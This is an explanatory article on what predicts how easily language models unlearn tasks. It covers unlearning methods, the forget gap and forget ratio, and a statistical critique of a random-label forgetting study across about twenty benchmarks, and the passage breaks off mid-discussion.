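# What predicts how easily a task or behaviour can be unlearned in language models

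## What does it mean to unlearn a task, and how is it measured?

Unlearning is further training or editing meant to make a trained language model lose a chosen ability, body of knowledge or behaviour without changing anything else. Developers want this because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the removal of their personal data, rights holders object to models that reproduce their books, and safety researchers worry about models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted material would be the sure remedy, but it costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for ways to change the finished one.

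These methods work better on some tasks than on others. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) applied the same procedure to about twenty tasks and found that models almost entirely lost the ability to do some of them, while performance on others hardly changed. Predicting which tasks or behaviours can be unlearned requires a way to measure unlearning, and researchers use several measures that do not always agree.

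### How a model changes in training

A language model is a network of numerical weights, seven billion of them in the Llama 2 model that Zhang and colleagues mainly used. It takes in text as small pieces called tokens. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which holds what the network has computed about the text up to that point. A final step converts the last hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A model can therefore hold information in its hidden states that never appears in its output, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring unlearning.

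Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A loss function measures how improbable the model finds the desired answer, and each update shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most unlearning reuses this machinery with two sets of examples. The forget set holds the examples used to remove the target, and the retain set holds examples that protect everything else. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general problem as the minimisation of a single sum:

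forget loss on the forget set + λ × retain loss on the retain set

The number λ sets how much weight protection gets against removal.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test bed for unlearning. The researchers used a language model to generate 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned other models until they could answer most of the questions. The task is then to remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. Because the authors do not exist, no other training data can have taught the model about them.

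Outside such controlled settings, the forget set is usually only a sample of what the model is meant to unlearn. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, uses research papers as its forget set for biology and tests the result with multiple-choice questions that are not used during unlearning. Success then depends on how far the effect spreads from the sample to the target knowledge.

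### Facts, skills and behaviours

Unlearning can target a fact, a skill or a behaviour. A fact is a single piece of knowledge, such as an author's place of birth. A skill is an ability that applies to an open-ended range of inputs, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A behaviour is a tendency in how the model responds, such as a habit of producing insults. Maini and colleagues also distinguish, within knowledge, between forgetting the answer to one question and forgetting everything about a person. They treat behaviour separately, as a matter of aligning models with human values.

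Skills and facts are hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues set out to study skills, but several of their tasks are science quizzes, which require factual knowledge. It is also unclear how much a model should forget when it unlearns a single fact. For example, if it is to forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it still connect the Eiffel Tower with the French capital? Yoon, Jun and No (2026) raise this difficulty in *Position* as part of a wider argument about the word "unlearning".

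### The methods that recur

Random-label forgetting fine-tunes a model on a task's questions with answers chosen at random. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used an earlier version on image classifiers as a baseline in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. Zhang and colleagues apply it to questions with two options, without a retain set. On each pass through the data, they randomly pick either the right answer or the wrong one (the distractor) and train the model to give it.

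Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set, which makes the right answers less and less probable. The method has no built-in stopping point, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's general performance soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish. The paper attributes this collapse to the size of the updates, which does not shrink even for examples the model has already forgotten. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on a retain set, so that each update lowers performance on the forget set while helping to maintain it elsewhere.

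Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which the same researchers proposed, keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens the push as an example fades. It multiplies the gradient-ascent update by

2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives the answer, q is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting. At the start p equals q and the factor is 1. With β set to 1, the factor is about 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value. SimNPO, the variant of Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer. Their complaint about NPO is that it wastes effort on examples the model barely knew and neglects those it had memorised well.

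Refusal training instead teaches the model to give a different answer. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues pair each forget-set question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" and fine-tune the model on these pairs together with the retain set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's hidden states rather than its answers. It pushes the hidden states that forget-set text produces in a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, while a retain loss keeps the hidden states for harmless text where they were (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*). *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced the method, and an early version of that paper calls it CUT and derives the direction from the contrast between prompts that address the model as a novice and as an expert. CUT lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy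 on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

### The forget gap and the forget ratio

To compare tasks with one another, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on a task with correct answers, then run random-label forgetting, and then test it on questions it has not seen. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the higher average probability per token. With two options, guessing yields an accuracy of one half. Two numbers summarise the result. With a for the model's accuracy once it has learned the task and f for its accuracy once it has been through forgetting, they are:

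forget gap = f − ½

forget ratio = (a − f) / (a − ½)

Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on a task after fine-tuning and 60% after forgetting, where chance is 50%. The forget gap is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so the model is still ten points above chance. The forget ratio is (0.95 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 0.78, so forgetting removed about 78% of the accuracy above chance. A ratio of 1 means complete forgetting, and 0 means none.

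The gap and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. A model that ends at 55% has a gap of 0.05 wherever it started. Its ratio is 0.89 if it started from 95%, in which case the procedure clearly worked, but only 0.17 if it started from 56%, when there was hardly anything to remove. Ratios for such weakly learned tasks are also noisy. Zhang and colleagues cap their test sets at 1,000 questions, and at that size sampling error typically moves an accuracy near one half by about 1.6 points. That shifts the ratio by less than 0.04 for the task that started from 95%, but by more than 0.25 for the one that started from 56%.

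Both numbers also depend on how strongly the model is trained to forget. Any ability will disappear if the updates are large enough, since the model as a whole breaks down. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a step size at which forgetting set in gradually, and stopped after 100 passes through the data or as soon as test accuracy dropped below 50%. Forgettability, meaning how far performance on new examples falls towards chance, is always relative to a particular step size and stopping rule. Because training stops once accuracy drops below 50%, the tasks that reach this threshold all end close to it, so the ratio is a poor guide to which of them were easiest to forget.

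### Five meanings of "easy to unlearn"

Researchers mean at least five different things when they call a target easy to unlearn, and one of them is a high forget ratio.

- Accuracy on new examples falls. This is forgettability in the sense just given. The word "new" matters, because a model can learn to answer the forget-set questions at random and go on answering fresh questions of the same kind correctly.
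- Few updates are needed. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, hold that some examples demand more frequent and larger changes to the weights before the model's recall of them drops below a set threshold. The natural measure would be the distance between the weights before and after. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so they substitute a score called Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD), which records how much an example's likelihood moves when small random changes disturb the weights. A low score marks a hard example.
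- Little else is damaged. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of their invented authors from a Llama 2 model, performance on the other invented authors fell sharply too. It fell less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts, so the harm was worst close to the target.
- Other phrasings are covered. Unlearning may change a model's output only around the exact wording used in training. To catch this, Maini and colleagues score a paraphrase of the right answer against several false ones. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) separates the formats further: its models learn about people from biographies, and the test after unlearning is whether they can still answer questions about them.
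- The ability does not return. Golatkar and colleagues measured how many passes of renewed training a classifier needed to recover what it had lost, and random labels did badly on that test. Other researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for the missing information in the hidden states.

Unlearning can meet some of these standards and fail others. Gradient ascent makes almost any task look easy to unlearn by the first two, since accuracy drops sharply after a few updates, but it fails the third because performance on other tasks drops too. A model that has learned to decline only one particular wording of a request passes the third but fails the fourth.

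Studies that look for predictors measure unlearning in different ways. Zhang and colleagues use accuracy on new examples, and Feng and colleagues start from the size of the weight changes. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports both how well the target is removed and what happens to retained material and general knowledge. It also introduces a score, Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD), which rates an example as hard when the pathways it uses inside the network resemble those of known hard examples. A hard example has a high CUD but a low MRD. A property that predicts one kind of difficulty may well fail to predict another, so studies that disagree about a predictor may have measured different outcomes.

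### The dispute over the word

None of the five meanings requires the model to resemble one that never saw the material. In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the training examples to be removed are precisely specified and the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without them. By this standard, most of the methods above are not unlearning: gradient ascent and NPO suppress outputs, RMU scrambles internal representations, and refusal training is a form of alignment.

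The distinction changes what counts as success. When Golatkar and colleagues wanted a face classifier to forget a hundred pictures of one celebrity, they also trained a classifier without those pictures. It got only 15.3% of them wrong, because it had learned to recognise the person from other photographs, so a model that got all hundred wrong would have been further from the goal. A low score can also overstate how much has been removed, as in an example from Yoon and colleagues. A developer trains a model on mathematical solutions without the right to use them, and must later remove their influence. The model could refuse every question from that collection and still keep the general mathematical skill it gained from training on it.

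This definition is stricter than many deployments need, since for them it is enough that users cannot extract the material. It is also hard to check, because retraining a large model for comparison is usually infeasible. Qiu and colleagues, who reviewed more than 180 papers, therefore adopt the looser goal that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should keep everything else. Yoon and colleagues reply that a standard still applies even if it is expensive to check. They say researchers who cannot retrain should name the substitute they compare against, or claim only that the model no longer discloses something. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each qualified use came with its own standard of evidence.

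Other work grades the results of unlearning instead of restricting the term. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels: suppressed behaviour, weakened knowledge, and removal from both outputs and internal representations. It places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why that level is so easy to reach. The last stage of the network can become insensitive to a piece of information, which keeps it out of the output, while earlier layers still encode it as before.

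The strict definition hardly applies to skills. Nobody can identify the training data that taught a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so there is no definite set to delete and no retrained model to compare with. Researchers have to use chance accuracy as the comparison instead, assuming that a model without the skill would guess. This is a reasonable measure of what a model does when asked, but it doesn't show what the model still contains.

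## How much do tasks differ in how well they can be forgotten?

Zhang and colleagues applied the same random-label training to each of their tasks. Accuracy on new questions fell to 50%, the level of guessing, on eight tasks. It stayed at 97% on another and ended in between on the rest.

### How the experiment worked

Zhang and colleagues cut every question in a set of well-known benchmarks down to two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance accuracy is 50% on every benchmark. The benchmarks cover common sense, science, reading comprehension, mathematics and toxic language, along with ten tests of language understanding. Several of those ten come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), including RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

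For each task, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 in two rounds. In the first round, it trained on up to 1,000 questions with the correct answers. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.003. Training stopped after 100 epochs (passes through the data), or sooner if the model got 99% of the training questions right. The researchers kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, or on the test set if the benchmark had no validation set.

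In the second round, the model trained on the same questions with random answers, at a learning rate of 0.0001, thirty times lower than in the first round. Training stopped after 100 epochs or when test accuracy dropped below 50%.

Because the random answers change from one epoch to the next, the model cannot memorise them, and the best it can do is treat both options as equally likely. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of p and the distractor 1 − p. Half of the draws ask for each, so the average loss is

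−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is one half. The average push on the difference between the two options' logits is proportional to p − ½. It is 0.45 when the model is 95% sure of the right answer, 0.10 when it is 60% sure, and zero at even odds. (The formula is a simplification, since real answers can run to several tokens and the model also gives some probability to other text.)

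The method worked on the training questions, making the models' answers nearly random. Tasks differed in whether answers also became nearly random on questions the model had not seen. The researchers tested each model on up to 1,000 new questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, after removing very long questions and any that also appeared in the training set.

### Results by task

The table gives accuracy after forgetting for thirteen of the tasks, from the main experiment with up to 1,000 training examples and from a smaller one with 100.

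| Task | What the model has to judge | 1,000 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 50% | 57% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 50% | 71% |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 50% | 59% |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 50% | 77% |
| ARC Challenge | The answer to a hard school science question | 50% | 66% |
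| PubMedQA | The answer to a question about a medical abstract | 63% | 73% |
| PIQA | Which of two methods achieves an everyday physical goal | 69% | 71% |
| SciQ | The answer to a science exam question | 76% | 84% |
| ToxiGen | Whether a statement about a group of people is toxic | 77% | 80% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 79% | 61% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 80% | 77% |
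| ARC Easy | The answer to an easier school science question | 86% | 84% |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows when a noun replaces its pronoun | 97% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues show the accuracies before forgetting only in a chart, so these figures give only upper limits on the forget ratios. The ratio for ARC Easy is at most 0.28, because even a fall from 100% after fine-tuning to 86% would give 0.14 / 0.50. The same calculation gives at most 0.62 for PIQA and 0.06 for WNLI.

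Zhang and colleagues conclude that common-sense tasks are harder to forget than tests of grammar and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). This holds as a tendency, since six of the ten language-understanding tasks ended at 50%, compared with one of the four that the researchers class as common sense. But there are large exceptions. RTE and MultiNLI test almost the same thing, yet they ended at 50% and 79%. The two parts of ARC, both made up of school science questions, ended 36 points apart. Because a task's subject predicts forgetting only roughly, the researchers then tested accuracy, confidence and the spread of hidden states as predictors.

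According to Wang and colleagues, 68% of the sentence pairs in MRPC mean the same thing, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 68%. MRPC's 80% is therefore 30 points above the nominal chance level, but only about 12 points above what a model could get without reading the sentences.

WNLI has only 634 training examples and 146 test examples, and the test answers are private. Its public development set reuses sentences from the training set in a way that causes a model that memorises the training examples to get the matching development examples wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that they used the publicly provided sets, but they don't explain which WNLI questions they scored. The 97% for WNLI is their most striking result, but it may depend on a small and unusual set of questions, so ARC Easy is a safer example of a task that resists forgetting.

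### Tasks that keep what the model has just learned

Zhang and colleagues sort the outcomes into three patterns by comparing accuracy before any fine-tuning, after training on correct answers, and after training on random answers.

On some tasks, training on random answers hardly changed accuracy on new questions, which stayed close to its level after fine-tuning. On others, accuracy fell below that of the original model, in some cases to 50%, so the model also lost some ability from its original training.

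In the remaining pattern, which lies between these two, accuracy fell but stayed above that of the original model. For example, training on correct answers might raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 85%, and training on random answers to the same questions might then lower it only to 75%. The researchers compare this to hysteresis in physics, as when a piece of iron stays partly magnetised after the magnetic field is removed.

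The difference in learning rates may account for part of this asymmetry, since updates that are thirty times smaller are less able to undo what the larger ones did. But the smaller updates still made the answers to the training questions nearly random, so their size cannot be the whole explanation. A run with equal learning rates in both rounds would help show how much of the asymmetry remains without this difference, though the higher rate could damage the model in general.

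### Does the number of examples matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether some tasks resisted forgetting because the model saw too few random answers to learn a general lesson. They repeated the forgetting stage with 100 examples per task and report a similar level of forgetting, so they rule out the number of examples as the main explanation.

This holds fairly well for the ordering of the tasks. Across the nineteen tasks in the paper's table, the correlation between the two sets of accuracies is 0.73, or 0.62 without WNLI. Accuracy on PIQA, ToxiGen and ARC Easy changed by no more than three points, so a tenfold increase in examples had almost no effect on how much the model forgot them.

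However, the number of examples can change whether an individual task looks resistant to forgetting. BoolQ ended at 77% with 100 examples and at 50% with 1,000, so a developer who tried only the smaller set would have judged it as resistant as MRPC. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 also lowered the final score on QNLI from 71% to 50% and on ARC Challenge from 66% to 50%. No task reached 50% with 100 examples, but eight did with 1,000. The researchers are more cautious about this in the table's caption than in the main text, acknowledging that some datasets show less forgetting with fewer examples.

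More examples did not always improve forgetting. Accuracy after forgetting was lower with 1,000 examples than with 100 on twelve tasks, the same on one and higher on six. The largest increase was on MultiNLI, from 61% with 100 examples to 79% with 1,000. Sampling error in the test is far too small to explain an 18-point difference. Chance differences between training runs might explain it, but the researchers report only one figure per task for each set size, so the variation between runs is unknown.

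The comparison also changes both the number of examples and the amount of training. The model's weights were updated after every three questions, so 100 epochs meant up to about 33,000 updates with 1,000 examples, but only about 3,300 with 100. BoolQ may have needed a greater variety of questions or just more training. Running the small set for ten times as many epochs would distinguish these explanations. A few benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 training examples. CB, another entailment test, has 250, and COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, has 400.

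### Flipped labels and other models

Random answers give the model a mixed signal, since half of them are correct. Perhaps resistant tasks would give way to a more consistent one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained models on flipped labels, which means that the wrong option was the target every time. The push no longer fades at even odds, and a model that learned the lesson perfectly would get nearly every question wrong. They adjusted the forget ratio to match, taking 1 − a as the lowest accuracy that a model could reach if it had an accuracy of a after fine-tuning. With f for its accuracy after forgetting, the ratio becomes

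forget ratio for flipped labels = (a − f) / (2a − 1)

A model that starts at 90% now has to fall to 10% to reach a ratio of 1. If it falls to 50%, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5.

The same tasks were again hard to forget, so the mixed signal is probably not the cause. The researchers attribute the pattern to how fine-tuning interacts with the tasks. But flipping labels is similar to randomising them, since both methods fine-tune the model on answers to the same questions. The ranking of tasks might differ under gradient ascent, NPO or RMU.

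A later experiment also found that the correctness of labels made little difference to performance on other tasks. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on Amazon reviews with correct labels and with deliberately wrong ones. Accuracy on IMDB film reviews was 48.65% with the correct labels and 48.80% with the wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was 3.34% with the correct labels and 4.02% with the wrong ones. This is weak evidence, because both models did so badly that wrong labels could hardly have lowered their accuracy further.

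Zhang and colleagues also ran their procedure on GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and is slightly weaker than Llama 2, and on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, about 98% fewer than Llama 2. Both reached lower accuracy than Llama 2 after fine-tuning, but their forget ratios followed broadly the same trends, including when the researchers trained on one task and tested on another.

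If resistance depended on some special feature of Llama 2, such a small model would probably not show the same pattern. But the researchers compare the models using coloured grids and do not calculate how closely the rankings agree. The ratios are also noisier for a weaker model, which barely learns some of the tasks.

### Why eight tasks ended at exactly 50%

After forgetting with the larger set, accuracy is exactly 50% on eight of the nineteen tasks (ARC Challenge, BoolQ, CoLA, QNLI, RTE, CB, COPA and the word-meaning test WiC) and higher on the rest. If the eight models were really guessing, their scores should have scattered around 50%, because guessing on 1,000 questions usually produces a score anywhere from 47% to 53%.

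The stopping rule is the most likely explanation. Training ended at the first test score below 50%, so a model whose accuracy was falling slowly would stop just under 50%, and 49.9% rounds to 50%. Even so, one would expect an occasional 49% or 48% among the eight, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why there are none. Alternatively, some models may have given the same answer to every question, which yields exactly 50% if each answer is correct half the time.

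Whatever the cause, a figure of 50% means that the model reached the threshold at some point within 100 epochs. The researchers do not report the epoch, which would have shown which of the eight tasks were easiest to forget. The results also do not show whether accuracy then stayed at chance or recovered. The figure measures only the model's answers, and the researchers' probes could still read the correct ones from its hidden states.

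Another weakness of the rule is that it uses the test questions to decide when to stop. A model that scores slightly above chance is checked up to a hundred times, and a single score below the threshold is enough for the task to count as forgotten. This could make some tasks look more forgettable than they are. The resistant tasks stayed above 50% at every check, so if anything the rule makes their resistance more convincing.

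Zhang and colleagues write that they used 21 tasks, but they name only 19 in the text and list the same 19 in the table.

### Would a different question format change the results?

Reducing every task to two options made the scores comparable, but the form of those options still differs between tasks. With the standard prompts the researchers used, the model chooses between the same few words every time, such as "yes" and "no", in thirteen of the nineteen tasks. In the other six, including ARC, PIQA and SciQ, the options are phrases that change from question to question.

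Whether a task's answers are fixed or varied does not seem to explain why some tasks resist forgetting. Fixed answers might be easier to forget because an update that shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" affects every question in the task at once, while varied answers offer no comparable shortcut. But with the larger training set, the average accuracy after forgetting is about 65% in both groups. BoolQ and ToxiGen both have yes-or-no answers and ended 27 points apart, while ARC Challenge and COPA fell to 50% although their answers vary.

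Question format has a clearer effect on how far forgetting generalizes. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) applied four unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then tested the models on several question formats. In Llama, refusal training reduced the probability of correct answers by 58.12% on direct questions but by only 5.67% on multiple-choice ones. Mistral showed similar differences between formats.

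*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a related problem with unlearning facts about topics such as the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. A model can stop giving the answer to some forms of a question but keep the underlying knowledge, so common tests may greatly overestimate forgetting. Every method looked worse when the researchers tested it with a more comprehensive set of questions.

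Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their models in the same two-option format, so a model that scores 50% on RTE might still do well if asked to explain in its own words whether one sentence follows from another. This limitation matters most for the easily forgotten tasks, because on a task like ARC Easy the model kept its ability even in the format used to remove it.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The master's thesis based on the work by Zhang and colleagues, which MIT dates to May 2025, has the same abstract as the original paper, with no results on newer models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and GPT-J and GPT-2 are older. Current models do better on many of these benchmarks before any fine-tuning, so they would learn less from the first round of training. The ranking of tasks might still hold for current models,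 but this has not been shown.

Some later studies remove whole skills by other means. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) does so without further training, for mathematics, Python programming and comprehension in seven languages. One of its methods relies on the finding that questions requiring the same skill produce similar activity inside the network. The method identifies the region where this activity falls and makes the model abstain whenever a question produces activity there. Performance on most of the targeted skills fell by more than 80% relative to its starting level, while performance on other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%.

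At least one method therefore works on broad skills. But the result is only loosely comparable to those from random-label training, because abstaining is different from choosing between right and wrong answers at random. The filter leaves the weights that perform the skill unchanged and only has to detect which questions to block. A skill could therefore be easy to block with a filter and still be hard to remove by training on random labels.

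*Reveal and Release* (2025) did use training to remove the model's programming ability. It trained on answers that the model itself had generated, with maths problems as the retain set. The share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt on MBPP+, a demanding programming test, fell to zero, while its mathematical ability survived. However, a score of zero on this test is not comparable to 50% on a two-option question. One serious error makes a program fail, so a model can score zero and still retain much of the knowledge that the problems require. With two options, even a slight remaining preference for the right answer can lead the model to choose correctly.

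## Does accuracy on a task predict how well it can be forgotten?

Zhang and colleagues plotted each task's accuracy after fine-tuning, which they used as a measure of difficulty, against its forget ratio and found no consistent relation. They concluded that the difficulty of a task does not predict whether a model can forget it, contrary to the common guess that hard tasks are harder to forget.

The two parts of ARC are an example. The Challenge questions are much harder than the Easy ones, yet training on random answers lowered accuracy to 50% on ARC Challenge and left it at 86% on ARC Easy. The order was the same with only 100 examples. Sampling error in these differences is about two points, so the choice of test questions cannot explain them.

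The model probably lost more accuracy on ARC Challenge than on ARC Easy, so a lower starting accuracy does not fully explain why it ended lower on ARC Challenge. It lost at most 14 points on ARC Easy, since it cannot have started above 100%. On ARC Challenge, it still had 66% accuracy after forgetting with 100 examples, so it must have started at about that level or higher.

This pair is a clear exception to the guess, but it doesn't show that easy tasks are harder to forget. Zhang and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and the full set of tasks shows no consistent trend.

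### What accuracy leaves out

A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it ranks the right option first, however small the lead. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace how much information this discards. The calculation starts with the log probability the model gives each option, converts these to probabilities, rescales them so that the available options add up to one, and then records only whether the right option came first.

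One study examined why test scores are so hard to forecast as models grow. For each question, it measured how strongly the amount of computing used in training correlated with the model's score at each step of the calculation from log probability to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, the correlation for the log probability of the right answer was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Only about 40% of questions reached that level once the score was rescaled to include the probabilities of the wrong options. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. A pattern that is clear in a model's probabilities can therefore be faint in its accuracy, and the same could be true of patterns in forgetting.

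Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 two-choice questions right on each of two tasks. On the questions it gets right, the correct answer has 99% of the two options' combined probability in the first task and 55% in the second. The correct answer therefore leads by about 4.6 logits in the first task and 0.2 in the second. If an update shifts every question by 0.5 logits towards the wrong answer, the model still gets all 900 right on the first task but none on the second. Accuracy was 90% on both tasks before the update, so it could not have predicted this difference.

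Real models show similar differences when developers compress them, which means storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them to save memory. Compression changes the weights without targeting any particular task. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of storing weights less precisely. Accuracy changed by no more than about two points on seven tests, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Answers with a small margin, where the model gave its first and second choices similar probabilities, were the most likely to change.

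In all five models listed in the same study, the average margin for correctly answered questions was more than twice as large on ARC Easy as on ARC Challenge. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the margins were 0.112 and 0.042. This would help explain why ARC Easy was hard to forget, although these models had not gone through the fine-tuning that Zhang and colleagues used. Margins are harder to compare between tests with different formats. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same model's margin was 0.715, probably because the model had to choose a single letter instead of scoring the full text of each option.

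Accuracy still roughly predicted how well a task withstood compression. One method that stores weights in four bits changed 3–6% of answers on PIQA and 8–16% on the harder MMLU. Dutta and colleagues report that easier tasks generally had fewer changes, which they explain by models choosing correct answers by larger margins. This is the opposite of the common guess about forgetting.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for small disturbances, which Felicio tested on a model's choice of the next token:

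share of choices that change ≈ ½ × density of margins near zero × average shift in the margin

The density is the share of choices that are almost tied, per unit of margin. The factor of one half is there because compression widens a margin as often as it narrows it. Unlearning consistently narrows the right answer's margin, so that factor would not apply, but the number of near-ties, which accuracy does not measure, would still matter.

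However, this reasoning may not extend to large changes. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examined what happens when developers convert models to eight-bit numbers. Margins predicted very well which answers changed when the conversion preserved accuracy, but they failed to when it altered most of the answers, because confident answers changed too. Unlearning that reduces a model's accuracy to chance is also a large change, so whether confidence predicts forgetting better than accuracy does needs to be tested separately.

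### The forget ratio contains the starting accuracy

Accuracy after fine-tuning is not only the proposed predictor. It is also part of the forget ratio, which makes a plot of one against the other hard to interpret. With a for accuracy after fine-tuning and f for accuracy after forgetting, the ratio can be written as

forget ratio = 1 − (f − ½) / (a − ½)

If f is one half, the ratio is 1 for any value of a. Eight of the nineteen tasks ended at 50%, so their starting accuracy cannot affect their ratios. Any relation between starting accuracy and the ratio would have to show up among the other eleven.

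For tasks that end above 50%, the ratio rises with starting accuracy even if the final accuracy is the same. This can hide a real tendency for easy tasks to keep more of their accuracy. For example, if a model falls from 70% to 60% on one task and from 90% to 70% on another, its forget gap rises with starting accuracy, from 0.10 to 0.20, but its ratio is 0.50 on both.

Dividing by a − ½ also magnifies sampling error. With n test questions, the standard error of an accuracy p is

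√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 questions, this is about 0.016 near one half. Dividing it by the distance between the starting accuracy and chance gives the error in the ratio:

| Accuracy after fine-tuning | Distance from chance | Typical error in the forget ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.035 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 0.26 |

A task that starts at 56% accuracy would need about 56,000 test questions for its forget ratio to be as precise as that of a task that starts at 95%. The table understates the problem because it ignores the error in the starting accuracy, which matters most when that accuracy is close to chance. This error also affects both axes of the plot. If a lucky choice of test questions raises the measured starting accuracy of a task that ends above 50%, it raises the forget ratio too.

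The ratio depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. On MathQA, a set of maths word problems, the model ended at 56% accuracy. The ratio would be 0.40 if it had started at 60%, and 0.80 if it had started at 80%. The hardest tasks are the most likely to start near chance, so the ratio is least reliable for the tasks on which the common guess needs testing.

Small test sets make this worse. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two versions of an unlearning method on tests of general abilities. The largest decline was 3.7 points on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, but this was just 0.67 standard errors, well within the range of chance. On a two-option test with 164 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be 0.039, and a task that started at 56% would have an error of about 0.65 in its ratio.

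Leaving out tasks that the model barely learned would remove the noisiest ratios. Plotting accuracy after forgetting against accuracy before forgetting would avoid ratios, but the stopping rule would still hold eight of the tasks at 50%.

### How much can about twenty tasks show?

Even with perfect measurements, about twenty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate relation. With 21 tasks, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. For the 19 tasks that Zhang and colleagues name, the threshold is about 0.46.

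If the true correlation were 0.4, an experiment with 19 tasks would detect it only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 47 tasks. Even if the 19 tasks had shown a correlation of zero, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.45 and 0.45. These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but several test entailment and two come from ARC, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

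The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong relation between difficulty and forgetting. A developer could not predict with any confidence, from a model's accuracy on a task, whether random-label training would remove its ability to do that task. Accuracy might still have a moderate influence, but the experiment included too few tasks to detect one.

### Evidence from later studies

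No later study appears to have compared starting accuracy with unlearning success across a similar range of tasks. Several come close, and they generally suggest that accuracy leaves out something important about how well a task can be forgotten.

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its small models learned invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. After training, accuracy on questions about the two groups was nearly the same, at around 80%. The researchers then used gradient ascent to make a model forget where the people in one group or the other worked. Accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model completed the biographies instead of answering questions, it kept about 20 points more accuracy on the frequent group.

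Equal starting accuracy was followed by equal forgetting in the question format but unequal forgetting when the test changed, so accuracy could not have predicted that difference. This result does not directly test forgettability as Zhang and colleagues use the term, because the questions were the same ones the researchers used for unlearning.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models facts in one language, made them unlearn those facts, and tested them in 174 combinations of language and script. Performance generally fell most after unlearning in the languages where fine-tuning had improved it most. At first sight, this seems to show that better-learned material is easier to forget.

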